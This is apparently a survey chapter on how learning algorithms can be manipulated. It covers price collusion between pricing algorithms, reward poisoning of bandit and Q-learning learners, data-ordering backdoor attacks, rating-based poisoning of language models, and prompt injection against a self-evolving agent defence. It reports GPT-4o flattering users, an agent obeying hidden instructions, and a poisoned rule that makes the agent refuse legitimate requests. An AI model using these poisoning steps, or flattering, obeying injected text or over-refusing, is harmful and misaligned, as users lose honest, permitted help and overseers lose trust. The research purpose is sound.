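The number 1/e comes from the optimizer's own trade-off. If the learner's best price earns it c, the optimizer's price can exceed any p with probability at most c/p, since otherwise p would earn the learner more than c. The distribution that reaches this limit at every price is known in auction theory as the equal-revenue distribution, and no other distribution that leaves the learner with c has higher prices. With very fine price steps, the optimizer earns c × ln(1/c) from it:

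| Learner earns (c) | Optimizer earns | Buyers pay on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

The optimizer does best at c = 1/e, but it would earn only slightly less with a distribution that has c = 0.5, and buyers would be even worse off.

Neither seller has a reason to change its algorithm. The learner faces a fixed distribution, so it cannot do better than a best response. The optimizer could earn nearly 1 per round for a while by always undercutting the learner, but the learner would lower its prices in response, and both would soon earn almost nothing. Because a no-swap-regret learner is non-manipulable, the optimizer cannot earn more in the long run than it would with its best fixed distribution. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that the two algorithms form an approximate Nash equilibrium,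 even when each seller may switch to any other pricing algorithm.

The learner earns about as much as the optimizer. This surprised Collina and Arunachaleswaran, who told Quanta Magazine in *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) that they had assumed the learner's owner would switch algorithms after noticing that a competitor was profiting at its expense.

### Which numbers are proved

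The average price of 2/e is a numerical finding. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues used a known method to compute the optimizer's best distribution for grids of k prices, with k up to 200. They found that each seller earns about (k − 1)/(ek). With 100 prices, each seller earns 0.36 and the average price is 0.73. Every price from 0.36 to 0.98 was then equally good for the learner, and a tiny extra probability on 0.99 was enough to move the learner to 0.98. These results agree with the equal-revenue calculation above, allowing for the price steps. They did not derive an exact formula for the grid or prove that the pattern holds for every k.

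They prove a more general but much weaker result. An optimizer that picks its price uniformly at random earns at least 6/625 (0.0096) per round in the long run against any no-regret learner. The learner could earn at least 1/5 per round by charging 1/2, so it will not settle on a price below 1/5. The optimizer makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price than the learner's.

They also prove that if the optimizer earns an average of c per round, the learner earns at least c²/8. To average c, the optimizer must charge c/2 or more in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. If the learner had charged c/2 throughout, it would have won at least half of the sale in each of those rounds, for an average of at least c²/8 per round. Its no-regret guarantee means it earns about that much or more.

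Any optimizer that does at least as well as random pricing therefore keeps the average price above a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however fine the grid, while competitive prices fall towards zero as the grid gets finer. But that fraction is only 0.0096. It is below the competitive limit on a grid of 100 prices, which is 0.02, and exceeds the competitive limit only on grids of more than about 208 prices. The claim that prices come close to the monopoly level depends on the computed figures.

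The proofs understate the effect of random pricing, though. On a fine price grid, the learner's best response to uniformly random prices is to charge 1/2. On average, the learner then earns 0.25, the optimizer earns 0.125, and buyers pay 0.375.

Both proofs also work, with 1/128 in place of 6/625, for a smoother market in which the more expensive seller keeps some customers. In both versions, buyers always buy, however high the prices, and each seller can see the distribution from which the other draws its price. Where high prices make buyers stop buying, even a monopolist would charge less, so the figure of 0.74 is not a forecast for a real market.

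### When both sellers learn

If the optimizer also used a no-swap-regret rule, prices would be competitive. Suppose the highest price that either seller keeps charging were 3/k or more. In the rounds where a seller charged that price, it could make a sale only by tying with its rival, and it would have earned more by charging less. It would therefore have swap regret, which the rule prevents, so neither seller keeps charging more than 2/k.

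Two mean-based learners also end up at competitive prices, even though an optimizer can exploit each of them in other games. Averaged over the other seller's past prices, the highest price, 1, always does worse than some lower price, so both learners almost stop charging it. They then abandon the next highest price for the same reason, and so on down. Each stage has to last long enough to outweigh everything the learners recorded earlier, so the time bound in the proof includes a factor of k^(3k), where k is the number of prices. For 20 prices, this factor is more than 10^78.

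Simulation results are more encouraging than that limit. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024) tested a range of bandit algorithms, including some that are not mean-based, and most converged to competitive prices. The main exception was UCB, which adds a bonus to the estimated profit of rarely tried prices and chooses the price with the highest total. Prices stayed high when all sellers ran the same version of UCB. One explanation in earlier research is that identical algorithms without randomness try the same prices at the same time, so they never produce data showing that undercutting is profitable. Prices quickly became competitive when some sellers used other algorithms, and UCB's effect on prices was much smaller with more than three sellers.

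Low external regret on both sides gives weaker protection. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) shows that the average price can then be as high as 2/e, the same figure as before.

| Learner's rule | Rival's rule | Long-run price |
|---|---|---|
| No swap regret | No swap regret | At most 2/k |
| Mean-based | Mean-based | At most 2/k |
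| No external regret | No external regret | Up to about 0.74 |
| No swap regret | Most profitable fixed distribution | About 0.74 |

The learner follows the same rule in the first and last rows, so an auditor who examines only that rule cannot tell which price buyers will pay.

### Whether this is collusion

Economists have usually attributed high prices among competing sellers either to sellers punishing each other for price cuts or to at least one seller failing to maximize profit. Harrington, whose proposal for regulating algorithms came up earlier, defines collusion as firms using strategies that reward a rival for keeping prices high and penalize it for lowering them.

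Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that their market fits neither explanation. The optimizer cannot punish anyone, and neither seller could earn noticeably more with a different algorithm. They suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to include strategies without explicit threats.

Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that the outcome is non-competitive but not collusive. Economists call prices competitive if they result from an equilibrium of the one-round game, and only the optimizer departs from that standard. (Hartline calls it the "first player", although it enters the market second in the original story.) He also rejects the claim that the optimizer behaves reasonably. It plans for the repeated game as a whole, and he thinks regulators need to curb such planning if they want competitive prices.

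Hartline's main argument is that collusion requires choices by both sides, and that each side must have had a reasonable way to refuse. When the chance of a sale at each price stays the same from round to round, any good pricing algorithm will find the most profitable price and charge it, which is all the learner does. If the law called the outcome collusion, the learner would be a party to it, even though it could have stayed out only by using a worse algorithm.

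This is a strong case for not blaming the learner, but deciding what to do about the optimizer is harder. A US court would find no agreement. The optimizer's pricing might look like a shop's regular price with frequent discounts, and its owner may not know what effect it has. Aaron Roth, one of Arunachaleswaran's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine that "one way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb", and pricing badly has not historically been illegal. Hartline accepts that a regulator may struggle to tell a naive seller from one that is manipulating the market, and concludes that regulators must act against both, which may be difficult in practice.

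Bichler and colleagues instead define collusion by its results, as persistently high prices that learning algorithms produce without any human designing them to. Under that definition, the outcome might count as collusion if a search algorithm found the optimizer's distribution, but not if a manager worked it out on purpose, although buyers would pay the same in both cases.

Both sides accept that the learner has low regret, that prices are high anyway, and that prices would be competitive if both sellers had low swap regret. They also agree that a ban on threats would miss this case. They disagree about what to call it, and Roth is less confident than Hartline that a regulator can find the right thing to prohibit. Hartline told Quanta Magazine that he would ban all pricing algorithms except those with no swap regret, but acknowledged that this would not prevent every bad outcome when such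 algorithms compete with humans.

Some recent laws and proposals instead try to limit the information that pricing algorithms exchange. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, criticize such measures in California and New York, along with federal proposals. They prove that in some games a no-swap-regret learner facing another gradual learner will earn more than it would have by repeating any single action. It can do so only because its changing actions come to reflect what the other player is doing. A ban on all such implicit information would therefore rule out algorithms that can make prices competitive, and it would do little to constrain the optimizer, whose prices never depend on its rival's.

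### Auditing one seller, or several

An audit of the optimizer would easily detect the problem. The learner always charges nearly 1, so the optimizer could have earned nearly 1 per round by charging slightly less. It earned 0.37, so its swap regret is about 0.63. Hartline and colleagues found that a seller can sometimes pass if the regulator overestimates its costs, but an overestimate would not help the optimizer here. Even at an assumed cost of 0.3, its regret would be about 0.52.

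The optimizer's owner could object that the optimizer has no policy regret, because the learner would have undercut any single price the optimizer repeated. The owner therefore has a financial reason to keep failing the audit, which only a penalty would change. The regulator would also have to audit sellers who set prices by hand and may keep none of the records required for the test.

The learner's own result puts no useful limit on prices, because the learner can have no regret at any average price up to nearly 1, as the equal-revenue table shows. Hartline, Wang and Zhang suggest "safe harbors", or protection from legal liability, for algorithms that pass a statistical test. The learner would deserve that protection, but a regulator could not infer from it that the market was competitive.

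Auditing more sellers can give a stronger guarantee of low prices. Collina and colleagues prove that if M sellers have no external regret, the long-run average price is at most M/e^(M−1), whatever the other sellers do. With one such seller the bound is 1, which excludes no possible price. It falls to 0.74 with two, 0.41 with three and 0.09 with five. In this simple game, two sellers with no swap regret are enough to bring the price down to 2/k, whatever the others charge.

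A single no-regret seller can still lower prices in a large market. Collina and colleagues consider N sellers whose AI agents hold the price at 1 in an equilibrium of the repeated game. One seller then changes to a no-regret rule, a switch they interpret as a human taking over the pricing. If that seller had been earning no more than the median, the price falls roughly in line with (1 + ln N)/N. They construct an equilibrium in which prices stay this high, with buyers paying 0.85 when there are two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred.

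In a large market, a typical seller earns little. In equilibrium, it could not earn much more by switching to a no-regret rule, so it would still earn little after switching. A no-regret seller that earns little must be facing low prices most of the time, since otherwise some fixed price would have earned it more.

The result fails if the seller that switches is the most profitable one, because the others may have been keeping their prices high without threatening that seller. Collina and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators may benefit from auditing less profitable sellers, instead of only the most successful. The result also fails if the remaining AI agents know who has switched and can settle into a new equilibrium. The price can then stay close to 1, however many sellers there are.

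## Altered rewards and reordered training data

An adversary that sits between a learner and the world can falsify the learner's record of its own results, whereas the sellers in the last section saw only real prices and sales. The learner's guarantee then helps the adversary, because a no-regret rule soon concentrates on whichever option looks best. The adversary can make its preferred option look best by interfering only when the learner tries something else, which happens less and less often.

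Researchers have studied altered rewards most fully for bandits, where a learner sees only the reward of the option it picked. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) lists news recommendation, advertising, search results and medical treatment among the uses of such learners. In large systems, one component picks the option, another collects the reward and a third updates the policy, so an attacker could change the reward as it passes between them. Dishonest users can do something similar from outside with fake reviews or automated clicks.

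### A million rounds and 1,400 altered rewards

Suppose a learner has two options that each give a reward of 1 or 0. The attacker's target gives an average reward of 0.5, and the other option gives 0.8. The learner uses UCB1, the standard version of the UCB rule from the last section. It adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / N) to an option's average reward, where t is the current round and N is the number of times the learner has picked that option.

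The attacker doesn't change the target's rewards. Whenever the other option pays 1, the attacker changes it to 0 with probability 5/8. The other option then appears to pay 0.8 × 3/8 = 0.3 on average, 0.2 less than the target.

Under the standard bound for UCB1, the learner picks an option that looks worse by Δ at most about 8 ln T / Δ² times in T rounds. For Δ = 0.2 and a million rounds, the bound is 8 × 13.8 / 0.04, or about 2,800 picks. The attacker changes the reward on half of those picks.

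| | Over a million rounds |
|---|---|
| Picks of the better option | at most about 2,800 |
| Altered rewards | about 1,400 |
| True reward lost | about 300,000 |
| Regret on the rewards the learner received | about 560 |

The learner loses more than 200 in true reward for each altered reward, but its measured regret is less than 0.001 per round, so it would pass an audit of external regret. Since it has only two actions, its swap regret is also low.

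The bound probably overstates how much the attacker has to do. The bonus for the better option falls below 0.2 after about 700 picks, and the bound is higher mainly because it allows for unlucky estimates.

A cruder attack, which changes every reward of 1 from the better option to 0, needs even fewer alterations. The option's average reward then appears to be 0, which is 0.5 below the target's. The learner picks the option at most about 440 times, and the attacker alters about 350 rewards. However, an option that never gives a reward may attract attention.

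Making the target look better would take far more tampering. To give it the same lead of 0.2, the attacker would have to make its reward appear to be 1 every time, which means falsifying about half of nearly a million rewards. Jun and colleagues point out that in a successful attack the learner picks the target in almost every round, so the attacker should avoid altering rewards in those rounds.

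### Attackers who do not know the average rewards

The attacker in the example used both averages to decide how many rewards to change. Jun and colleagues call this an oracle attack. They show that it works against any algorithm whose regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, and that the total alteration also grows only logarithmically. But real attackers rarely know the averages. Without them, an attacker could subtract a fixed amount from the other options' rewards, but this works only if the amount exceeds the largest lead that any of those options has over the target. If an option averages 0.8 and the target averages 0.5, subtracting 0.2 leaves the option at 0.6, so the learner would still choose it over the target.

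Jun and colleagues therefore design attacks in which the attacker estimates the averages during the attack. They assume that each option's rewards vary around a fixed average and that the attacker knows σ, a measure of how much the rewards vary. They also assume that the attacker sees every pick and every reward, and can change a reward by any amount. The last assumption is a real limitation, and they note that bounded rewards would require a new analysis.

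**Against UCB**, the attacker acts when the learner picks anything other than the target. It lowers the reward just enough to bring that option's recorded average below the target's by a safety margin plus a distance Δ₀ of its choice. The safety margin allows for error in the averages. With high probability, the learner then picks each other option at most

2 + 9σ² ln T / Δ₀²

times. If σ and Δ₀ are both 0.1, this is 147 picks in ten million rounds. The total alteration grows with ln T.

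In a simulation of that length with two options, the learner picked the target in all but two rounds, compared with only 156 times without the attack. The attacker made one large alteration near the beginning that lowered the other option's average so far that the bonus could not make up for it.

An **ε-greedy** learner usually picks the option with the best average reward but sometimes picks at random. The attacker cannot prevent the random picks, but it can ensure that the target has the best average in all other rounds. If the chance of a random pick falls in proportion to 1/t, as is common, the total alteration again grows with ln T. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds, the learner picked the target 9,994 times with the attack and 6 times without it.

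An attacker that knows the number of rounds in advance can steer UCB with even less total alteration. It can choose a larger Δ₀ for a longer game, so that the total grows only as the square root of ln T. The other options' original lead over the target then adds only a fixed amount to the total, however long the game.

### Attackers who do not know the algorithm

Keeping the algorithm secret does not protect a learner if outsiders can assume that it has low regret. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, prove this for bandits whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and can follow any sequence fixed in advance. (The paper uses losses, which equal 1 minus the reward.) They assume that the learner's total regret over T rounds is at most M × T^α, where M is a constant and α is at least 1/2 but less than 1. EXP3, the bandit version of exponential weights, achieves α = 1/2.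 The attacker needs to know α or an upper bound on it, but doesn't know the algorithm or the future rewards. The altered rewards must stay between 0 and 1.

A bandit learner observes only the reward of the option it chooses. If the attacker replaces each reward with an entry from a table of false rewards, the learner receives the same feedback as it would if the table were true. Its regret guarantee therefore applies to the false rewards.

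Suppose the target always pays at least some amount ρ. The attacker leaves the target alone and changes every other reward to 0. The proof is then short:

1. Each time the learner picks another option, it adds at least ρ to its regret on the false rewards.
2. That regret cannot exceed M × T^α, so the learner picks other options at most M × T^α / ρ times.
3. The attacker pays at most 1 for each of those picks and nothing for the rest, so the total alteration has the same limit.

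Since α is less than 1, both quantities, divided by the number of rounds, approach zero as the game gets longer. A learner with a stronger guarantee, meaning a smaller α, takes less tampering to mislead.

Ma and Zhou tested the attack on EXP3 with a target that always pays 0.5 and another option that always pays 1.

| Rounds | Share of rounds in which EXP3 picked the target | Total alteration | Alteration per round |
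|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 81.5% | 185 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 872 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 96.3% | 3,670 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 14,500 | 0.01 |

Without the attack, EXP3 picked the target in 1.5% of the million rounds. The attacker needed many more alterations than in the UCB1 example, partly because EXP3's regret bound grows with the square root of T rather than the logarithm of T.

If the target's reward is sometimes or always 0, lowering the other rewards to 0 may only produce a tie. The attacker then also has to raise the target's reward in almost every round. It can keep the total change to the rewards small if the target's lead shrinks over time.

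If the attacker gives the target a reward lead of about T^(−c) over an EXP3 learner's other options, the learner can pick those options about T^(1/2 + c) times before it exceeds its regret bound. Maintaining the lead requires the attacker to alter rewards by a total of about T^(1 − c). The best compromise is c = 1/4, which makes both quantities grow with T^(3/4). In a test where the target's true reward was always 0 and the other option's was always 1, this attack made EXP3 pick the target in 92.4% of a million rounds. The total alteration was about 114,000, or 0.11 per round.

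Ma and Zhou also prove that an attack that works against every algorithm with regret of order T^α must sometimes alter the losses by a total of at least order T^α. Their proof uses a version of EXP3 with a very low learning rate, which abandons an option only after recording a total loss of about T^α from it. The attacker therefore has to supply about that much false loss.

They describe their attack as asymptotically optimal, but the two bounds match only when the target's reward is always at least ρ. In the general case against EXP3, the attack changes rewards by a total of about T^(3/4), while the lower bound is T^(1/2). The lower bound also doesn't apply to attackers who know which algorithm they face, and the logarithmic attacks of Jun and colleagues change rewards by much less.

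A learner could serve an attacker even if its regret on the true rewards stayed low. Suppose two products are equally popular and a seller wants a recommender to show only one of them. The recommender loses no clicks by doing so, so its regret is zero. If the other product earned 0.001 more clicks per round on average, the regret over a million rounds would be 1,000. That is the square root of the number of rounds, which is within EXP3's guarantee.

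Defences that limit regret under a corruption budget therefore don't necessarily stop an attacker from promoting a target. In the test where the target's reward was 0.5, a version of EXP3 designed for such a budget picked the target in 63% to 98% of a million rounds, depending on how large a budget its designers assumed.

Ma and Zhou mention that a seller could also make its product more rewarding by giving out coupons. The resulting clicks would be genuine, so a search for false data would find nothing, but they would affect the learner in the same way.

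### Poisoning a learner that moves between situations

In reinforcement learning, an action affects both the learner's reward and its next situation. An attacker may therefore have to lead the learner to a particular situation before changing what the learner does there. Zhang, Ma and colleagues study this problem for Q-learning. Their attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm, watches the learner's table of estimates, and can change each reward by at most Δ.

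If Δ is small enough, the attack fails. Q-learning multiplies a reward that is k steps away by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor below 1. Adding Δ to every reward therefore raises an estimate by

Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ / (1 − γ),

which is 10Δ if γ is 0.9. The attacker can raise the estimate for one action by this much and lower the estimate for another, so it can close a gap of at most 20Δ. Suppose the best action leads every alternative by 1 in every situation. An attacker limited to less than 0.05 per reward then cannot stop the learner from eventually finding the best policy. An attacker that can change each reward by more than 0.95 can impose any policy it likes. Between these limits, the theorems don't settle the matter. Both results assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation and reduces its learning rate at a suitable pace.

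Zhang, Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that moves along a row of five positions. The learner loses 0.1 for every move and gains 1 for reaching the right-hand end, so it should always move right. The attacker wants it to move left and keep bumping into the wall. Attacks that change each reward by less than 0.0069 are certain to fail, and attacks that change it by more than 0.132 can succeed. Attacks at 0.1 also succeeded in experiments, so exceeding 0.132 is not necessary.

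The time an attack takes depends on whether the attacker responds to the learner's progress. A non-adaptive attacker decides in advance how to alter the reward for each action in each situation. The learner then has to discover the altered rewards by exploring, and it may need a long run of lucky random moves to reach a distant position. An adaptive attacker uses false rewards to guide the learner there:

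1. It ranks the situations where it wants to change the learner's behaviour, starting with the one farthest from the learner's usual starting point.
2. It alters rewards so that the learner moves towards that situation.
3. Once the learner arrives, it alters rewards until the desired action has the highest estimate.
4. It moves on to the next situation without undoing its earlier work.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove that the number of steps this attack takes grows only polynomially with the number of situations. The proof assumes a grid-like environment, episodes that are not too long, and an attacker that can make large enough alterations. It also assumes that the attacker targets only a few situations, about the logarithm of the total number.

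In the five-position example, a non-adaptive attack that could change each reward by at most 0.2 left the learner off the attacker's policy for about 9,430 of 100,000 steps. An adaptive attack with a limit of 1 needed about 30 steps, and a version refined with reinforcement learning needed 13. The larger limit explains part of the difference, because at a limit of 0.1 the adaptive attacks were no faster than the non-adaptive ones.

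With a limit of 2 for all attacks, the researchers then varied the length of the row from 3 to 12 positions. The time grew roughly exponentially for the best non-adaptive attack they found and linearly for the adaptive ones. Their general theorem gives only an exponential upper bound for non-adaptive attacks, so the evidence that such attacks need exponential time comes from these small examples.

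As in the bandit case, an attacker can succeed without knowing the learning algorithm. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker that knows the true environment but not the learner's algorithm or internal parameters. The attacker alters the environment so that its target policy beats every other policy by a fixed margin. A learner with low regret in the altered environment will then rarely deviate from the target policy.

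The attacker that Rakhsha and colleagues studied can change both the reward for an action and the situation that follows it. In stock management, for example, supply and demand determine the next situation, so an attacker who influences either one can mislead the learner without touching its rewards. They found that an attacker who alters both rewards and transitions can succeed with smaller changes than one who alters only one of them.

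### Poisoning as a control problem

Planning also helps an attacker that alters data points instead of rewards. In the control problem that Zhang, Zhu and Lessard set up, the attacker's cost in each round is

λ × (how far the learner is from the attacker's goal) + (how much the attacker altered the data point),

where λ sets the importance of the goal. The attacker tries to minimize the total over time, with less weight on later rounds. Since it knows the update rule f, it can calculate where a series of altered inputs would lead.

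The attacker cannot see future data, so it simulates them from the data it has seen. It plans a series of alterations, makes only the first, and plans again in the next round. Engineers call this model predictive control. If the data come from a finite list, the attacker's loss from not knowing their true distribution shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of data points observed.

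In one experiment, the learner estimated the centres of two clusters of numbers. The true centres were −1 and +1. The learner's estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to move them to −3 and +3. The learner received 500 data points and adjusted its estimates in small steps.

| Attacker | Total cost to the attacker |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 3,643 |
| Minimizes the cost of the current round only | 3,372 |
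| Plans 100 rounds ahead | 1,265 |
| Knows all 500 data points in advance | 1,256 |

The short-sighted attacker failed because one altered data point moves the learner so little that a large alteration never seems worthwhile. The planning attacker made large alterations early, then used small ones to hold the estimates in place. Tests on ten real data sets showed similar behaviour.

An attacker can do this without the formula for f. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard also trained an attack by reinforcement learning without using the formula, and its total cost was 1,267. The training required a simulation of the learner, so secrecy may still slow an attacker down.

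**Choosing which data to alter.** An attacker that can alter only a few data points must choose them carefully. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies a learner that uses gradient descent on a stream of examples. The attacker knows the whole stream in advance and can change at most K examples.

The best positions for false data points depend partly on the size of the learner's steps. The learner in the first section, which always moves halfway towards a new data point, gives the latest point a weight of 1/2 and the point from ten rounds earlier a weight of 1/2,048. An attacker that cares about the final state should therefore alter the last few points. If the steps shrink quickly, an early false example can move the learner a long way, and later genuine examples may be unable to bring it back. Wang and Chaudhuri found that learners with rapidly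 shrinking steps were more vulnerable.

One attack aims to make the learner perform badly throughout by altering a block of examples at the beginning, then more at regular intervals to keep the learner from recovering. An attacker who wants to spoil only the final classifier can instead search for the block whose alteration does the most damage. In the experiments, spoiling the final classifier was easier than causing harm throughout.

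### Genuine data in a harmful order

An attacker who controls only the order of the training data can still do damage, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train neural networks, trains the network on small batches of examples. The theory behind it assumes that each batch is a random sample, but developers rarely check this.

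The effect of reordering depends on the learner's step size. Suppose a learner starts at 0 and moves a fraction η of the way towards each data point. It ends at η(1 − η)a + ηb if a comes before b, and at ηa + η(1 − η)b if b comes first. The difference is η²(b − a). With η = 1/2, this is a quarter of the distance between the points, but with η = 0.01 it is only a ten-thousandth.

Shumailov and colleagues derive a similar result for neural networks, where batch order affects only terms that contain η² or a higher power. Each term is small, but there is one for every pair of batches, or about 500,000 in one pass through 1,000 batches. An attacker can therefore do a lot of damage by choosing an order in which the effects add up.

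The attacker has no access to the network and doesn't know the data in advance. During the first epoch, or pass through the data, the attacker leaves the order unchanged and trains a small model of its own on the same batches. From then on, it ranks the data by how badly this model predicts them and uses the ranking to reorder them, for example from easiest to hardest. It can either reorder whole batches or sort the individual examples into new ones. Either way, the network still trains on every example once per epoch.

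The researchers tested this on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and on classifying news articles. The table gives the accuracy on new examples after the best training epoch, with ranges for four different orders.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 91% | 76% | 91% |
| Whole batches reordered | 78–80% | 51–54% | 90–92% |
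| Individual examples reordered | 26–31% | 18–31% | 57–89% |

The bottom row understates the damage to the image classifiers. They did best in the first epoch, before the attack started, and were little better than chance in almost all later epochs. Even a brief attack could have lasting effects. In one test, the attacker interfered only in the tenth epoch, and accuracy was still 3 percentage points lower at epoch 100.

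Reordering whole batches did much less harm if the training program drew new batches for every epoch, with accuracy falling by at most 1.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100. Sorting individual examples remained effective, and one order limited CIFAR-10 accuracy to 35%.

**Hidden triggers.** Shumailov and colleagues also used genuine images to plant a backdoor, which makes a network give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern. Attackers normally plant a backdoor by adding the pattern to training images. In this attack, the attacker instead works out how images with the pattern would change the network, then looks for a batch of genuine images that would change it in nearly the same way.

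| Training data | How often the pattern produced the attacker's answer |
|---|---|
| Normal | about 10% |
| Images with the pattern added | over 99% |
| Genuine images, attacker can inspect the network | up to 91% |
| Genuine images, attacker cannot inspect the network | up to 68% |

The two lower figures are averages of results that varied widely with the answer the attacker wanted. They also come from a pattern that covered the whole image. A less extensive pattern of white lines succeeded at most 34% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, so a routine test would probably have missed the backdoor. Besides controlling the order, the attacker must be able to repeat some images and leave others out.

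The networks in these experiments were small even by the standards of 2021, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a large model would respond today. The networks were also trained with many passes through a fixed dataset, whereas an online learner may see each item only once.

Neither the training code nor the individual examples would look wrong to an auditor. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to prove where the randomness in their data selection comes from. Developers can do this when a program draws batches from a stored collection. But a service that updates on each click as it arrives draws no random sample, and its users decide what it learns from next.

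## Language-model agents steered through feedback and experience

Many chat services ask users to rate answers, and developers may use those ratings to train the next version of the model. Training changes the model's weights, so it affects everyone who uses the model. A language-model agent, which carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, can also learn while its weights stay fixed. After a task, it saves a rule, a skill or a note as text, and it reads the relevant entries before later tasks. That text is part of the agent's state, as defined in the first section.

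An auditor can read a rule that an agent stores as text but can't easily find a false belief among billions of weights. The update procedure, though, is harder to audit when the agent learns by writing text. Weight updates follow a formula, and an auditor can check that the program implements it. An agent that writes its own rules uses a language model to decide what lesson to draw from a task, and no formula defines the right lesson. The auditor can confirm only that the agent called the model at the right point and stored the output.

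### One user's ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed on small open models how one ordinary user's prompts and ratings could change a model for everyone. The model writes the answers, so to obtain a false one, the attacker gives it a true statement and a false one and asks it to pick one at random. The attacker upvotes the false statement and downvotes the true one. In one experiment, the false statement described an invented animal, the "wag", as a real species.

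The random choice matters because a user can't reward an answer the model never gives, and rewarding one it always gives changes little. The attack works best when both answers are about equally likely. With such prompts, GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, and two open models with about seven billion parameters gave it 47% and 68%.

Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr, one of the small models, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attacker and 1,800 from a public set of ordinary preferences. The training method, KTO, makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted answers less likely, while keeping the model close to its original version. The researchers then asked the model about the same subjects without asking it to choose at random.

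| False or harmful content | Chosen over a correct answer | Given in answer to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| The invented animal | 65% (5% before the attack) | No effect |
| Fake financial news | 81% (34% before the attack) | No effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

In the open-ended tests of the invented animal and the fake news, the model still gave its original answers when the attacker supplied 2,000 of 5,000 examples. In a preliminary test where the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. So the attack could make the model prefer a falsehood when given both options, but rarely made it produce one in open-ended tests.

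The exception was insecure code, where the model wrote programs that skipped a security check on the website they connected to. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can strengthen a habit the model already has more easily than they can replace its existing knowledge. The 53% in the table is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so the open-ended result is more worrying.

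Ordinary feedback did little to dilute the attack. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. They attribute this to the attacker's examples all pushing the model in the same direction, while most ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and doesn't counteract them.

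They also tried DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The effect was much smaller, at about 11% on forced choices and 5% on open questions, although they call the results comparable.

In their experiments, Hillel and colleagues built the interaction logs themselves and trained the model once, on at most about 10,000 examples. A large commercial service collects far more ratings, can filter out suspicious accounts, and can combine ratings with other training signals. The study therefore shows that the method has a weakness, but not that one person could change a commercial chatbot with 200 ratings.

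KTO ran as its designers intended, so an audit of the training code would have found nothing wrong. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test also barely changed. An auditor could have found the damage by asking about wags, but only if they knew that wags were the target. A review of the feedback would have been more likely to catch the attack, because one account had repeatedly asked for a random choice and always preferred the same answer. The attacker could make this pattern harder to spot by varying the wording, which Hillel and colleagues found did not weaken the attack.

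### GPT-4o and the ratings of ordinary users

User ratings can also worsen a model's behavior without an attacker. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI judged that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

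OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. It had no specific test for sycophancy, and such a test could have revealed the problem. The user trial was poorly suited to revealing it because the trial relied on the same preferences that had helped cause the drift. Searching for fake ratings would not have helped either, because the ratings were genuine.

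### A defence that learns too much from one attack

An outsider carries out a prompt injection by getting an agent to obey instructions hidden in the emails or web pages it reads. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) propose SED, a system that learns from such attacks by turning records of harmful behaviour into written security rules and retrieving the relevant ones for later tasks. They report that on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, SED reduced the success rate of targeted injections to 0.42%, compared with 3.7% for the best rival defence.

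Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, found that an attacker can exploit this learning process without touching SED's memory. The attack took place in AgentDojo's simulated version of Slack, a workplace chat service:

1. The attacker hid an instruction in content that the agent would read, and the agent obeyed by adding an outsider to a private channel.
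2. SED's judge, a language model that reviews completed tasks, correctly marked the episode as harmful.
3. SED wrote a rule to prevent a repetition and stored it.
4. The agent received the rule when a real user asked it to add or invite someone, and often refused.

SED should have learned to ignore membership changes requested in untrusted content, but the rule it wrote could instead treat all membership changes as unsafe.

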